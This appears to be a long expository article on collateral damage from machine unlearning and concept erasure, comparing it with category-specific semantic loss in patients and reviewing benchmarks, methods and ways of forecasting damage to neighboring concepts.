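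Anand and colleagues concluded that concepts fade gradually. Their evidence is mostly descriptive, because the patients didn't all draw the same animals and scoring drawings is partly subjective. But the drawings fit the idea that concepts consist of shared and distinctive parts. In the earlier example, the horse vector was 3a + h and the donkey vector was 3a + k, where a stands for "animal". Losing h and k would leave two identical generic animals. Losing distinctive parts doesn't explain the four-legged duck, because it gained a feature that ducks don't have. Patients apparently fill gaps in their knowledge with features of more typical animals.

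A person with semantic dementia would presumably lose "donkey" before "horse", because donkeys are less familiar. A developer who wants to remove "horse" and keep "donkey" needs the opposite. Similarly, in image generators, poorly learned concepts such as "oboe" got worse no matter which concept researchers removed.

### Losing living things and keeping objects

Other patients lose some categories much more than others. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes four people who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged their temporal lobes. All four recognized manufactured objects better than living things and foods.

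Two of them could speak well enough to describe pictures and define words. J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student, identified 90 percent of the objects in pictures but only 6 percent of the animals and plants. S.B.Y., a naval officer, identified 75 percent of the objects and none of the living things. They had the same difficulty with spoken names, so the problem wasn't limited to vision. J.B.R. could explain what a briefcase was for but said "don't know" when asked about a parrot, and S.B.Y. described a wasp as a "bird that flies". The names of the living things were about as common in speech as those of the objects.

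Warrington and Shallice gave three of the patients an easier test, in which they heard a word and chose among five pictures from the same category. Guessing would score 20 percent.

| Patient | Animals, percent correct | Foods, percent correct | Objects, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 67 | 60 | 98 |
| K.B. | 45 | 55 | 85 |
| I.N.G. | 80 | 85 | 97 |

J.B.R. did far better with animals on this test than when he had to describe them. The pictures came from books for young children, so the animals were probably more familiar, and he took this test more than two years later. But the gap between living things and objects remained.

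Some patients have more trouble recognizing objects than living things, which suggests that the reverse pattern doesn't occur simply because living things are harder to recognize. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) summarizes results from two people who had had large strokes in the left side of the brain. One of them matched words to pictures correctly for 86 percent of animals and 96 percent of flowers, but only 63 percent of objects.

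Even these selective deficits are much broader than the loss of one concept. Researchers described more than a hundred such patients after 1984, but none whose loss was confined entirely to one domain of knowledge. The encephalitis patients kept more of their general knowledge than their specific knowledge. J.B.R. could identify only 8 percent of living things from their names but gave the correct broader category for 90 percent.

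J.B.R. did consistently fail to recognize some drawings. He identified 68 percent of a set of 40, mostly of objects, and recognized largely the same ones when he took the test again later that day. But whether he recognized a drawing hardly predicted whether he could define the word for what it showed, so failing to recognize a picture didn't mean he had lost the whole concept.

### Why musical instruments fail with living things

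J.B.R.'s loss didn't follow the division between living and nonliving things. Warrington and Shallice asked him to define 12 words from each of 26 categories. He defined 10 body parts, 10 vehicles and 10 pieces of furniture, but no fruits, vegetables, flowers or trees. He defined 6 animals, but only 2 musical instruments, 2 kinds of cloth and 1 precious stone. A healthy person of the same age and occupation defined all 12 instruments.

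Warrington and Shallice suggested that people distinguish living things mainly by sensory features such as color and shape, and manufactured objects mainly by function. Panis, Torfs and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*, describe this as a theory with two stores of knowledge, one sensory and one functional. Damage to the sensory store would impair knowledge of living things most, but it could also affect knowledge of precious stones and cloth.

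The sensory/functional account can also explain the pattern for musical instruments and body parts. People know both animals and musical instruments largely by sight and sound, as Gainotti (2015) points out in *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization*. They know tools and body parts largely through action and touch, which could explain why patients who have trouble with manufactured objects often have trouble with body parts too.

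The psychologists Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued instead that evolution gave the brain separate systems for recognizing living and nonliving things, because quickly recognizing predators and food helped people survive. Supporters of this domain-specific account attribute the odd groupings to differences in how familiar the items are, how common their names are and how early people learn them. But Gainotti cites a study that controlled for familiarity, word frequency and picture complexity, and still found that patients who had trouble with living things also had trouble with musical instruments. Gainotti concludes that the evidence doesn't yet show whether the categories are innate or develop from experience.

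Other patients have losses that are hard to fit into two large domains. In *Questioning the living/nonliving dichotomy*, Siri, Kensinger and colleagues describe J.P., who had severe difficulty with fruits, vegetables and musical instruments but could sometimes recognize animals and birds. In *When living things and other 'sensory quality' categories behave* (2001), five encephalitis patients' performance on edible substances, materials and liquids closely matched their performance on living things, but only one of them had a marked deficit for living things.

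If the sensory/functional account is right, a list of neighbors based on ordinary categories may miss some of the damage. Violins and canaries belong to different categories, but the same damage could impair both concepts if they depend on the same knowledge of sounds. The domain-specific account predicts that damage to the system for animals will mostly spare knowledge of instruments, unless it also reaches other systems.

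Under the sensory/functional account, patients who have lost only visual knowledge should still know what animals do and where they live. But Farah and McClelland cite a patient who recognized only 58 percent of animals from nonvisual descriptions that healthy people had rated as easy, such as "king of the jungle".

### Damaging a network on purpose

Farah and McClelland tried to solve this problem with a connectionist model, a small neural network that imitates a mental ability. To estimate how much each kind of knowledge matters, they first gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the living things and objects from Warrington and Shallice's experiment. Half the students underlined descriptions of appearance, and half underlined descriptions of what the thing does or is for. The students underlined an average of 2.68 visual and 0.35 functional descriptions for each living thing, and 1.57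 visual and 1.11 functional descriptions for each object.

The network had separate units for visual and functional knowledge but no separate part for living things. Even so, damage to the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of objects. This may be because, in the students' averages, 88 percent of a living thing's descriptions were visual and 12 percent were functional, compared with 59 and 41 percent for an object.

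Damage to the visual units also impaired the network's functional knowledge of living things, which fits the patient who couldn't recognize the king of the jungle. The units activate one another, and a living thing's few functional units depend heavily on activity from its many visual units, so they may fail even when undamaged. Deleting the band members' surnames from the earlier word network could harm "Beatles" in the same indirect way.

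The model's explanation depends on the ratio of visual to functional knowledge, and researchers dispute that ratio. Caramazza and Shelton repeated the underlining experiment but compared sensory descriptions with all other descriptions, including general facts. Gainotti reports that they found no significant difference between living things and objects.

The hub-and-spoke model explains the more general loss in semantic dementia. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018) describes an early version with 48 objects. Separate groups of units, the spokes, represented names, verbal descriptions and visual features, and exchanged information through a shared group, the hub. The network learned to produce the rest of the information about an object from one part, such as its name, and similar objects came to have similar patterns of activity in the hub. When researchers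 gradually removed the hub's connections, the network lost its knowledge much as people with semantic dementia do.

Rogers and colleagues attribute the order of loss to how precise the hub's pattern must be for the network to retrieve each fact. If damage pushes the pattern for "camel" toward the patterns for "horse" and "cow", the network can still retrieve the fact that a camel has a mouth, because all three animals do, but it may fail to retrieve the hump. Damage impairs less familiar concepts more because the network has learned their distinctive features less firmly and separated them less clearly from similar concepts.

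Such models show that this kind of storage could produce the symptoms, but not that the brain uses it. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* (Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues, 2023) argues that many hub models rely on circular reasoning. Researchers assume that the hub represents meaning, damage it, and then conclude from its disrupted activity that the model has lost meaning. The paper's model has 12 connected brain areas and no hub assigned in advance. Shtyrov and colleagues predicted that damage to its front temporal area would impair object words more than action words, because object words depended more on the nearby visual areas. The results matched this prediction. A loss that looks general may therefore still affect some categories more than others.

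### The same network with different damage

Researchers often infer how the brain stores concepts from which ones are impaired together after damage. Hart, Berndt and Caramazza, in *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction*, note that this kind of research assumes that damage follows the healthy system's organization. Simulations give reasons to doubt that it always does.

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) tested an earlier claim about the hub-and-spoke model. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had reported that cutting random connections impaired animals and artifacts about equally, as in semantic dementia, while adding random noise to the weights impaired animals more, as in encephalitis. They proposed that the two diseases damage the same system in different ways.

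Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 items. The first set came with published software for the model, and they generated the second from the model's original specification. In both sets, animals resembled one another more than they resembled artifacts. The researchers then damaged the networks in four ways and tested how well the damaged networks could name the items.

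| Damage | Result with the first set | Result with the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting random connections | No clear difference | Artifacts worse |
| Adding noise to the weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, but by less |
| Removing random hub units | Animals slightly worse | Artifacts slightly worse |
| Shrinking all weights | Animals worse | Artifacts worse |

Which category suffered more thus depended on both the kind of damage and the training data. When Guest and colleagues generated 20 versions of the second set, the effects of removing units and shrinking weights varied so much that neither category clearly suffered more. The effects of cutting connections and adding noise were more consistent.

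A small difference in the data seems to explain much of the contrast. Animals had about 42 features each in the first set and 36 in the second, while artifacts had similar numbers in both. When the researchers gave the animals in the second set about as many features as those in the first, they reproduced the first set's results.

The kind of damage doesn't always matter. Guest and colleagues found that four of five kinds had equivalent effects in a model of everyday action sequences. But the hub-and-spoke results give reason not to infer a network's organization directly from its failures. *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* used another connectionist model to show that widespread damage, as well as localized damage, can produce deficits that look specific to a category.

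### Damage that isn't aimed at a concept

Unlike a developer trying to remove one concept from a neural network, encephalitis and semantic dementia destroy large areas of the brain regardless of which concepts those areas support. If a patient loses the concepts of horse and donkey together, the brain might use the same cells for both, or it might use separate cells within the same damaged area. It isn't possible to tell which from the patient's symptoms. A precise cut could remove one concept and spare the other if the cells were separate, and perhaps also if only some of them were shared.

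Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts part of the brain with magnetic pulses, is the closest thing to an aimed lesion in people. *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports both kinds of impairment in the same people. Stimulating the front of the temporal lobe impaired processing of both living things and manufactured objects, while stimulating part of the parietal lobe, higher up and further back, mainly affected manufactured objects. Differences between patients therefore can't be the only reason some losses are general and others selective. But the researchers targeted a brain region rather than a concept, and even the selective effect covered a broad category.

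Researchers also know less about patients than about edited models. Nobody had tested J.B.R.'s knowledge of fruit before his illness, and patients may relearn some concepts during recovery. All four of Warrington and Shallice's patients had severe memory loss, so they had lost much more than a few categories.

Published cases can be unrepresentative too, because researchers tend to study patients with striking symptoms. S.B.Y. could define more than 90 percent of abstract words but only 50 to 76 percent of concrete ones, depending on how common the words were. A few people with semantic dementia show the same unusual pattern. But *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* (Hoffman, 2015) reports that all 19 people with the disease whom one laboratory tested over about ten years understood concrete words better than abstract ones.

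With an artificial network, by contrast, researchers can test every related concept before and after an edit, restore the original weights, and try another edit on an identical copy.

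## How to measure damage to neighboring concepts

Researchers often rely on a broad benchmark such as MMLU to check an edited network. As the CRISP results showed, such benchmarks can miss damage to related subjects, because they average it with everything else. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions are about subjects close to the target. If accuracy on those 20 falls from 60 percent to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four options, the overall score falls by only 0.7 percentage points.

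In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for the failures that such averages hide. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. To find holes near the target, they had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. For example, a passage on mixing the ingredients of a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

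They used RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from one model, and used three other methods to remove from another model harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. MT-Bench, shown in the table, is a broad test with written answers that are also graded out of 10.

| Method | MMLU, percent correct | MT-Bench | Keyword questions, average grade | Keyword answers with the lowest grade afterwards |
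|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 46% |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75% |
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 39% |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 32% |

The question format could again explain part of the contrast with MMLU. But RMU lowered the keyword score by 43 percent and the MT-Bench score by only 4 percent, though both tests require written answers.

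Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7 percent on questions selected to cause failures. They trained a language model to write questions that an unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the ones that worked. After filtering, 75 questions remained for RMU, and nearly all of the answers got the lowest grade. These results show that the unlearned model has more gaps than the keyword questions reveal, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one.

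### From one score to a curve

RippleBench measures damage at many distances from the target. Rinberg and colleagues define the loss on a concept c as

Δ(c) = U(original model, c) − U(edited model, c)

where U is a measure of performance, in their case the share of multiple-choice questions about c that the model answers correctly. The ripple curve is

R(x) = average of Δ(c) over all concepts c at distance x from the target

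If the original model answers 70 percent of the questions at distance 5 correctly and the edited model answers 55 percent, R(5) is 15 points. The curve would drop to zero immediately for a method that removed only the target, and would be flat for one that made the model equally worse at everything.

Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. A language model named the topic of each question, producing 584 topics. For each topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and the language model wrote five questions about each article. The resulting benchmark has 352,961 different questions at 999 distances from the original topics. For "Influenza B virus", the ten closest articles include other influenza viruses, those ranked 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing,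 and those beyond 500 include a database program.

On Llama 3 8B, all eight unlearning methods did the most damage near the target, but they differed in how much accuracy recovered with distance. GradDiff, which raises the error on hazardous text, and TAR, which also trains the model to resist relearning, lowered accuracy sharply at every distance. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. RR and PB&J, which act on activations, had little effect on distant topics.

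The evidence that damage declines gradually isn't entirely consistent. In an earlier version of the paper, which used about a seventh as many different questions, Rinberg and colleagues concluded that damage depended more on whether a topic was one of the targets than on its distance from them. If shared features cause the damage, it should fade gradually as concepts have less in common, whereas a sudden drop at the edge of the target would fit better with a method that mostly affects particular topics.

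In every version of the benchmark, the methods hurt performance on the original WMDP-Bio questions far more than on new questions about the same or neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave most of the concept intact. But RMU trains on biology papers, not on the test questions. The gap may also arise because the new questions are about different things. For example, a WMDP-Bio question about how anthrax bacteria produce their toxin is matched to the article on the bacterium, and a new question based on that article may be about something harmless.

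ELM's curve was nearly the same in four families of models, with between 7 and 34 billion weights, and RMU's was nearly the same in the two families where Rinberg and colleagues tested it. They conclude that the curve depends mainly on the method. This seems to conflict with Wybitul and colleagues' finding that the same method does less damage in models that keep subjects more separate. However, developers trained all four families in broadly similar ways, mostly on English text, so the models may not differ much in how separate they keep subjects.

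The curve also depends on when the removal stops. Over eight saved stages, accuracy fell steadily under RMU, but under ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

### Testing the benchmark on people

Rinberg and colleagues checked the benchmark with more than 5,200 responses from 61 online workers. They used the easier biology questions and a second set covering 100 familiar topics such as photosynthesis and gravity. When one article was among the ten closest to a topic and another was far away, workers picked the closer one 85 to 97 percent of the time. When both were far away, workers did no better than chance. The overall shape of a ripple curve is therefore meaningful, but a difference between ranks such as 300 and 600 probably isn't.

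The workers answered 71 to 76 percent of the generated questions correctly when they could see the facts behind them, and 46 to 48 percent when they couldn't. They also matched article excerpts to the right topic 85 to 90 percent of the time.

The benchmark could still distort the curves because the correct answer is B or C for 82 percent of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons, because both models answer the same questions. But an edited model that knew nothing would score 44 percent if it always answered C and 10 percent if it always answered A.

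The other problem is that each question counts at about eight distances on average, because an article can be close to one target topic and far from another. Some of the damage measured at large distances may therefore be damage to articles close to a different target.

### Neighbors in image generators

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduces a benchmark called SEE, which combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red metallic chair". In one of its results, removing "cup" damaged "wine glass". Across all targets, six removal methods lowered recognition of the concepts meant to be kept from about 92 percent to between 53 and 68 percent. Recognition fell more for concepts more similar to the target. But when the target is "car", the concepts meant to be kept include forks and handbags as well as buses, so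 the average mixes neighbors with unrelated controls.

SEE also tests for damage that recognition rates can miss. For example, after "couch" is removed, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

*EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of neighbors: objects that look alike (cat and cheetah), artists with similar styles, members of the same narrow category (goldfish and koi), and things that people often mention together (sun and moon). The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested concept. Lower numbers are better in the first two columns, which cover the removed objects and their synonyms, such as "kitten" for "cat". Receler, one of the methods in the table, adds small layers trained to resist attempts to bring the target back.

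| Method | Target object | Synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Same category | Often mentioned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
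| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |

After Receler removed a concept, similar objects kept 77 percent of their original recognition rate, but members of the same category kept only 40 percent and similar artists 33 percent. A study that tested only similar objects would have made Receler look about as safe as ESD or MACE.

Pictures can also get worse while remaining recognizable. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of pictures of neighboring concepts, one from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE, the least damaging of the five methods. They preferred the quality of the original model's picture 74 percent of the time and the edited model's 10 percent.

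Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, choose neighbors automatically. They generate pictures of every class in a dataset, such as its dog breeds, convert each picture into a list of numbers with an image encoder, and average the lists for each class. The target's "adjacency set" is the five classes whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's average.

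In one study, ESD completely removed all nine targets tested: three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds. But the classifier recognized their neighbors in only 4 to 48 percent of pictures, with an average of 21 percent. In EraseBench, its classifier recognized similar objects in 66 percent of pictures after ESD. The classifiers differed, and ESD removed the targets less completely in EraseBench, but much of the gap probably arises because EraseBench's neighbors are less similar to their targets. For example, a cat has less in common with a cheetah than a Welsh springer spaniel has with other spaniels.

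### Choices that change the answer

The choice of neighbors can favor a particular method. Thakral and colleagues' method, FADE, trains the model to preserve the target's neighbors (its "adjacency set"), and they evaluate it on neighbors chosen the same way. Even if FADE scores well, it may not preserve concepts related to the target by use or association as well as those related by appearance. Amara and colleagues excluded from their test the concepts that image generators struggled to draw. This makes the test more reliable, but it leaves out weakly learned concepts like "oboe", which are especially easy to damage.

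The results also depend on how distance between concepts is measured. RippleBench ranks Wikipedia articles by the similarity of their text, and for the herbicide Agent Orange the closest article is about an album of the same name, with "Blood orange" sixth. Ranks also depend on how much Wikipedia covers a subject. The 400th article for influenza may still be about a related virus, while the 50th for a small ethnic group may be off topic. The cosine similarity between texts is easier to compare across topics, and the gap between the WMDP-Bio questions and their neighbors looks smaller on that scale. Neither measure shows how close two concepts are inside the edited model, so testing whether shared representation predicts damage requires measuring distance in the model's activations.

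Comparisons between methods are also misleading if one removes less of the target. UCE preserved neighbors best in EraseBench, but the target was still recognizable in 42 percent of pictures and its synonyms in 68 percent. Combining removal and preservation in one score doesn't solve this. Thakral and colleagues use the harmonic mean, 2EP / (E + P), where E is the erasure score and P is the preservation score. A method that scores 100 on erasure and 50 on preservation gets 67, and so does a method with those scores reversed. It is fairer to run each method at several strengths and compare the results where removal is equal, as Wybitul and colleagues did.

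Two methods that remove a concept equally well by one test may differ on another. AdvUnlearn and Receler left the target object recognizable about equally often, but AdvUnlearn left the target's synonyms recognizable almost twice as often as Receler did. In SEE, after the removal of broad categories such as "vehicle", members of the removed category still appeared in more than 80 percent of cases for six of the categories.

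A loss on neighboring concepts indicates local damage only if the loss on unrelated concepts is smaller, as it was in Wang and colleagues' horse experiment. If a method lowers accuracy by 20 points on neighbors and by 15 points on unrelated concepts, only 5 points are specific to the neighbors. EraseBench's comparison of the five methods includes no unrelated concepts, so it can't separate local damage from general damage.

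### Comparing with a retrained model

These benchmarks compare the edited model with the original, so they may blame the removal method for losses that would have occurred anyway. Examples of one concept can help a network learn related ones, so a network that never saw the target might also be worse at its neighbors. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore compare the edited model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. The total loss then has two parts:

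original − edited = (original − retrained) + (retrained − edited)

The first part is the loss that any model trained without the data would show. The second is the loss caused by the procedure.

In their main experiment, Dolgova and Stich trained a network to sort small pictures into 100 classes, then tried to remove the influence of half of its couch training pictures. A network retrained without those pictures recognized 49.6 percent of new couch pictures, while the network edited by gradient ascent recognized 31.0 percent, so the editing procedure accounts for a loss of 18.6 points. If the original network had recognized 60 percent, comparing the edited network with the original would have put the damage at 29 points.

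Here, too, the damage was hard to see in the overall average. After gradient ascent, the network recognized 98.6 percent of the training pictures it was supposed to keep recognizing, compared with 99.9 percent for the retrained network. For couch pictures alone, the figures were 66.6 and 99.7 percent. With several methods, the gap between the edited and retrained networks grew as pictures became more similar to the removed ones.

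Dolgova and Stich prove that gradient ascent has this effect in linear regression, where a model with weights θ predicts a number for an example x by computing θ · x. Raising the error on a removed example f adds a multiple of f to the weights, so the prediction for another example q changes by the same multiple of q · f. The extra squared error on q, compared with retraining, is on average roughly proportional to (q · f)². If all examples have the same length, one with a cosine of 0.6 to the removed example has about 36 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.1.

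For a simple classifier, further training on the retain set can provably make the edited model match the retrained one on that set while leaving errors on new examples similar to the removed ones. A test that reuses examples from the retain set can therefore miss the damage.

Retraining is slow, which limits its use as a baseline. In the couch experiment it took 26 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for gradient ascent, and retraining a large language model is usually impractical. Dolgova and Stich tested only image classifiers.

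A retrained model may also be the wrong goal. The retrained network still recognized 47 percent of the removed couch pictures, because it had learned from the other half of the couch pictures. That is acceptable if someone has asked for their pictures to be deleted, but removing a dangerous ability may require the edited model to perform worse at it than a retrained model would.

### Whether the neighbor should survive

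Some losses near the target are intended. The article that RippleBench ranks closest to "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", which a developer would presumably want the model to forget. A developer may also have to remove some harmless knowledge if the model can use it to rebuild the target. Rinberg and colleagues therefore don't define an ideal ripple curve.

Ko and colleagues ran into this conflict when they tried to repair knowledge holes. They trained a model unlearned with LLMU on the questions it had failed, and afterward none of its answers to the keyword questions got the lowest grade. But the share of harmful answers to prompts in the forget set rose from zero to 10 percent. When they used a different training objective, which penalizes differences between two models' output probabilities, the share rose to 90 percent.

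This doesn't prove that the lost knowledge was part of the target. LLMU may have hidden the harmful knowledge without deleting it, in which case almost any further training could bring some of it back. Repeating the repair with unrelated questions that the model could still answer after unlearning would help distinguish between these explanations.

A more direct test is to retrain a model on the neighboring concepts but not the target. If the model can still answer questions about the target, that knowledge probably comes from the neighbors. For instance, the network that Cheng and colleagues trained without aquarium fish still classified many of them as fish.

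### A short protocol

1. Before the removal, list the related concepts and decide which should go, which should stay and which could do either. A list fixed in advance also allows a fair test of any forecast of the damage.
2. Choose neighbors in at least two ways, such as expert judgment and similarity in the model's activations. Include some that the model knows only weakly, and keep the test examples out of the removal method's training data.
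3. Add unrelated controls that the original model handles about as well as the neighbors, and test them in the same format.
4. Test the original model first. For language models, use written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, and shuffle the options.
5. Run each removal method at several strengths and compare methods where they remove the target equally well. Check the removal with synonyms, narrower examples and indirect prompts.
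6. Plot the damage against distance, publish the numbers behind the plot, and report neighbors and controls separately. List the concepts that suffered most.
7. If possible, retrain a model without the forget data, on a smaller scale if necessary, and report how much of the loss it shares.

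## Predicting the damage before removal

If overlap between concepts causes the damage, developers should be able to predict it. Su and colleagues tried to predict it for Wikipedia passages.

They used a small separate network to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They grouped the passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets from each topic. They removed each of the 100 sets from fresh copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with three methods, for a total of 600 removals. The first method was gradient ascent, with no protection for other text. The second, negative preference optimization (NPO), is a gentler version that pushes less as the model moves away from its original predictions. The third, UNDIAL, trains the model to copy its own original predictions, but with lower probabilities for the target words.

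### Damage near and far from the target

Su and colleagues measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. After gradient ascent, Llama's perplexity was 5.20 times its original level on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42 times on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods. On the forget set, gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity to 12.85 times its original level, while NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity to between 1.05 and 1.65 times.

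The difference between near and far was much smaller when Llama answered multiple-choice questions about the passages. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Only 0.7 points of the same-topic loss were specific to the topic, and Su and colleagues give no margin of error. The rest was general damage, as expected from a method that does nothing to protect other knowledge. The removal was also far from complete, since the model still answered 52 percent of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 61 percent before.

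### The damage ratio

To compare removals of different strengths, Su and colleagues divide the damage to the evaluated text by the damage to the forget set:

ρ = log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on the evaluated text) / log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on the forget set)

The ratio is 0 when the evaluated text is undamaged and 1 when it is damaged as much as the target. For Llama under gradient ascent, the average figures give a ratio of log 3.80 / log 5.20, or 0.81, for the same topic and log 2.42 / log 5.20, or 0.54, for other topics.

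The ratio measures damage to the neighbor relative to damage to the forget set, so it can be high even when both are small. If a weak removal raises perplexity on the forget set to only 1.05 times its original level, a ratio of 0.81 means the neighbor's perplexity rises to 1.04 times its original level, which hardly matters. The ratio is also unstable for weak removals. With the same rise on the forget set, the ratio jumps from 0.61 to 1 if the neighbor's perplexity rises to 1.05 times its original level instead of 1.03.

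### A forecast from the texts alone

The predictor estimates this ratio from 80 features of the texts and their embeddings. Some measure a property of one set of passages, such as their length, variety of words or similarity to one another. Others compare the forget set with the evaluated set, for example by measuring the distance between their average embeddings. The predictor doesn't use the model's weights, activations or gradients.

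Su and colleagues tried three statistical methods, one linear and two that combine many decision trees. They trained each method on eight topics and tested it on forget sets from a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been the test topic. They then tested the methods on a held-out tenth topic. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the damage ratio that the forecast explains. The last column uses whichever statistical method did best on the first nine topics, because a developer couldn't know which would do best on the tenth.

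| Model and removal method | First nine topics, best result | Tenth topic, best result | Tenth topic, method chosen on the first nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The distance between the average embeddings mattered most, with less damage at greater distances. Longer passages in the forget set, and passages that resembled one another, were associated with more damage. For Llama, predictions based only on the relation between the average embeddings ranked the damage about as well as the full predictor under UNDIAL, but less well under the other two methods. The overall quality of the rankings is unclear because one table gives a rank correlation of 0.59 for the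 full predictor with Llama under UNDIAL, while the text gives at least 0.86 for what appears to be the same test.

These results support the idea that overlap in the data influences which texts are damaged. They don't show that a developer can forecast which of a target's close neighbors will be damaged most, because the scores pool near and distant texts. Su and colleagues also split training and test data only by forget set, so the same evaluated texts could appear in both, and the predictor may have already learned which ones were fragile. Each version of the predictor needs results from about 90 earlier removals with the same model and method, so it is most useful to a developer who expects to run many more.

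### Forecasting which facts survive

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* predicts which target facts a model can still recall after unlearning, but not the damage to related concepts. The researchers linked names that occur together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They then scored how entangled each prompt's knowledge was by adding 0.85ʰ for every mention of a name, where h is the number of links from that name to the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions Harry, someone one link away and someone two links away scores 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 = 2.57.

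High-scoring facts survived better under a method that trains the model to give generic answers, but worse under gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers. The researchers suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other target facts, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. A forecast that works for one removal method can therefore predict the opposite of what happens under another.

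The best predictor had an AUC of 0.834. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt that the model answered factually above one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the predictor also used the removal method, model size, and the subject and style of the prompt. A third of the 28,800 cases came from models that had not undergone unlearning, and knowing which cases these were makes recall much easier to predict. When the researchers trained a simpler version on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUC was only 0.65 to 0.69.

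They also rewrote prompts to name more or fewer people and things. Naming more of them raised recall from 11 to 69 percent with the generic-answer method but lowered it from 13 to 4 percent with gradient ascent. They consider this evidence of causation, but the rewriting also changed how much information the prompts contained, as when "a spell" became "Protego Totalum". Before the rewriting, high-scoring prompts had 37 percent recall under gradient ascent and low-scoring ones had 13 percent, which is puzzling because that method usually shows the opposite pattern.

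### Forecasts from gradients

Another way to predict the damage is to compare the model's gradients for different facts. A small change to the weights along the gradient of one fact's probability changes another fact's probability in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. When the gradients point in similar directions, an edit to one fact should therefore affect the other.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the cosine between gradients to predict the effects of editing facts. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for example, the model should also conclude that he speaks Arabic. The cosine had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well such intended changes spread. But it had no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, which are the ones that matter for collateral damage.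 High similarity also didn't ensure that the changes made sense. A fact and its negation had very similar gradients, and edited models also answered "Syria" when asked where DiCaprio was not a citizen.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, use gradients to calculate how much damage a small step must do. Suppose the gradients of the error on the forget set and the retain set both have length 1, and their cosine is c. The step may have length at most R and must raise the error on the forget set by at least Q. Unless c is below −Q/R, the smallest possible change in the error on the retain set is approximately

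cQ − √(1 − c²) √(R² − Q²)

With R = 1 and Q = 0.5, a cosine of 0.6 gives 0.30 − 0.69 = −0.39. The error on the retain set can therefore fall even though the two gradients are fairly similar, because the step can include a repair that doesn't affect the target. A cosine of 0.9 gives 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07, so some damage is unavoidable, as it is for any cosine above 0.87 in this example.

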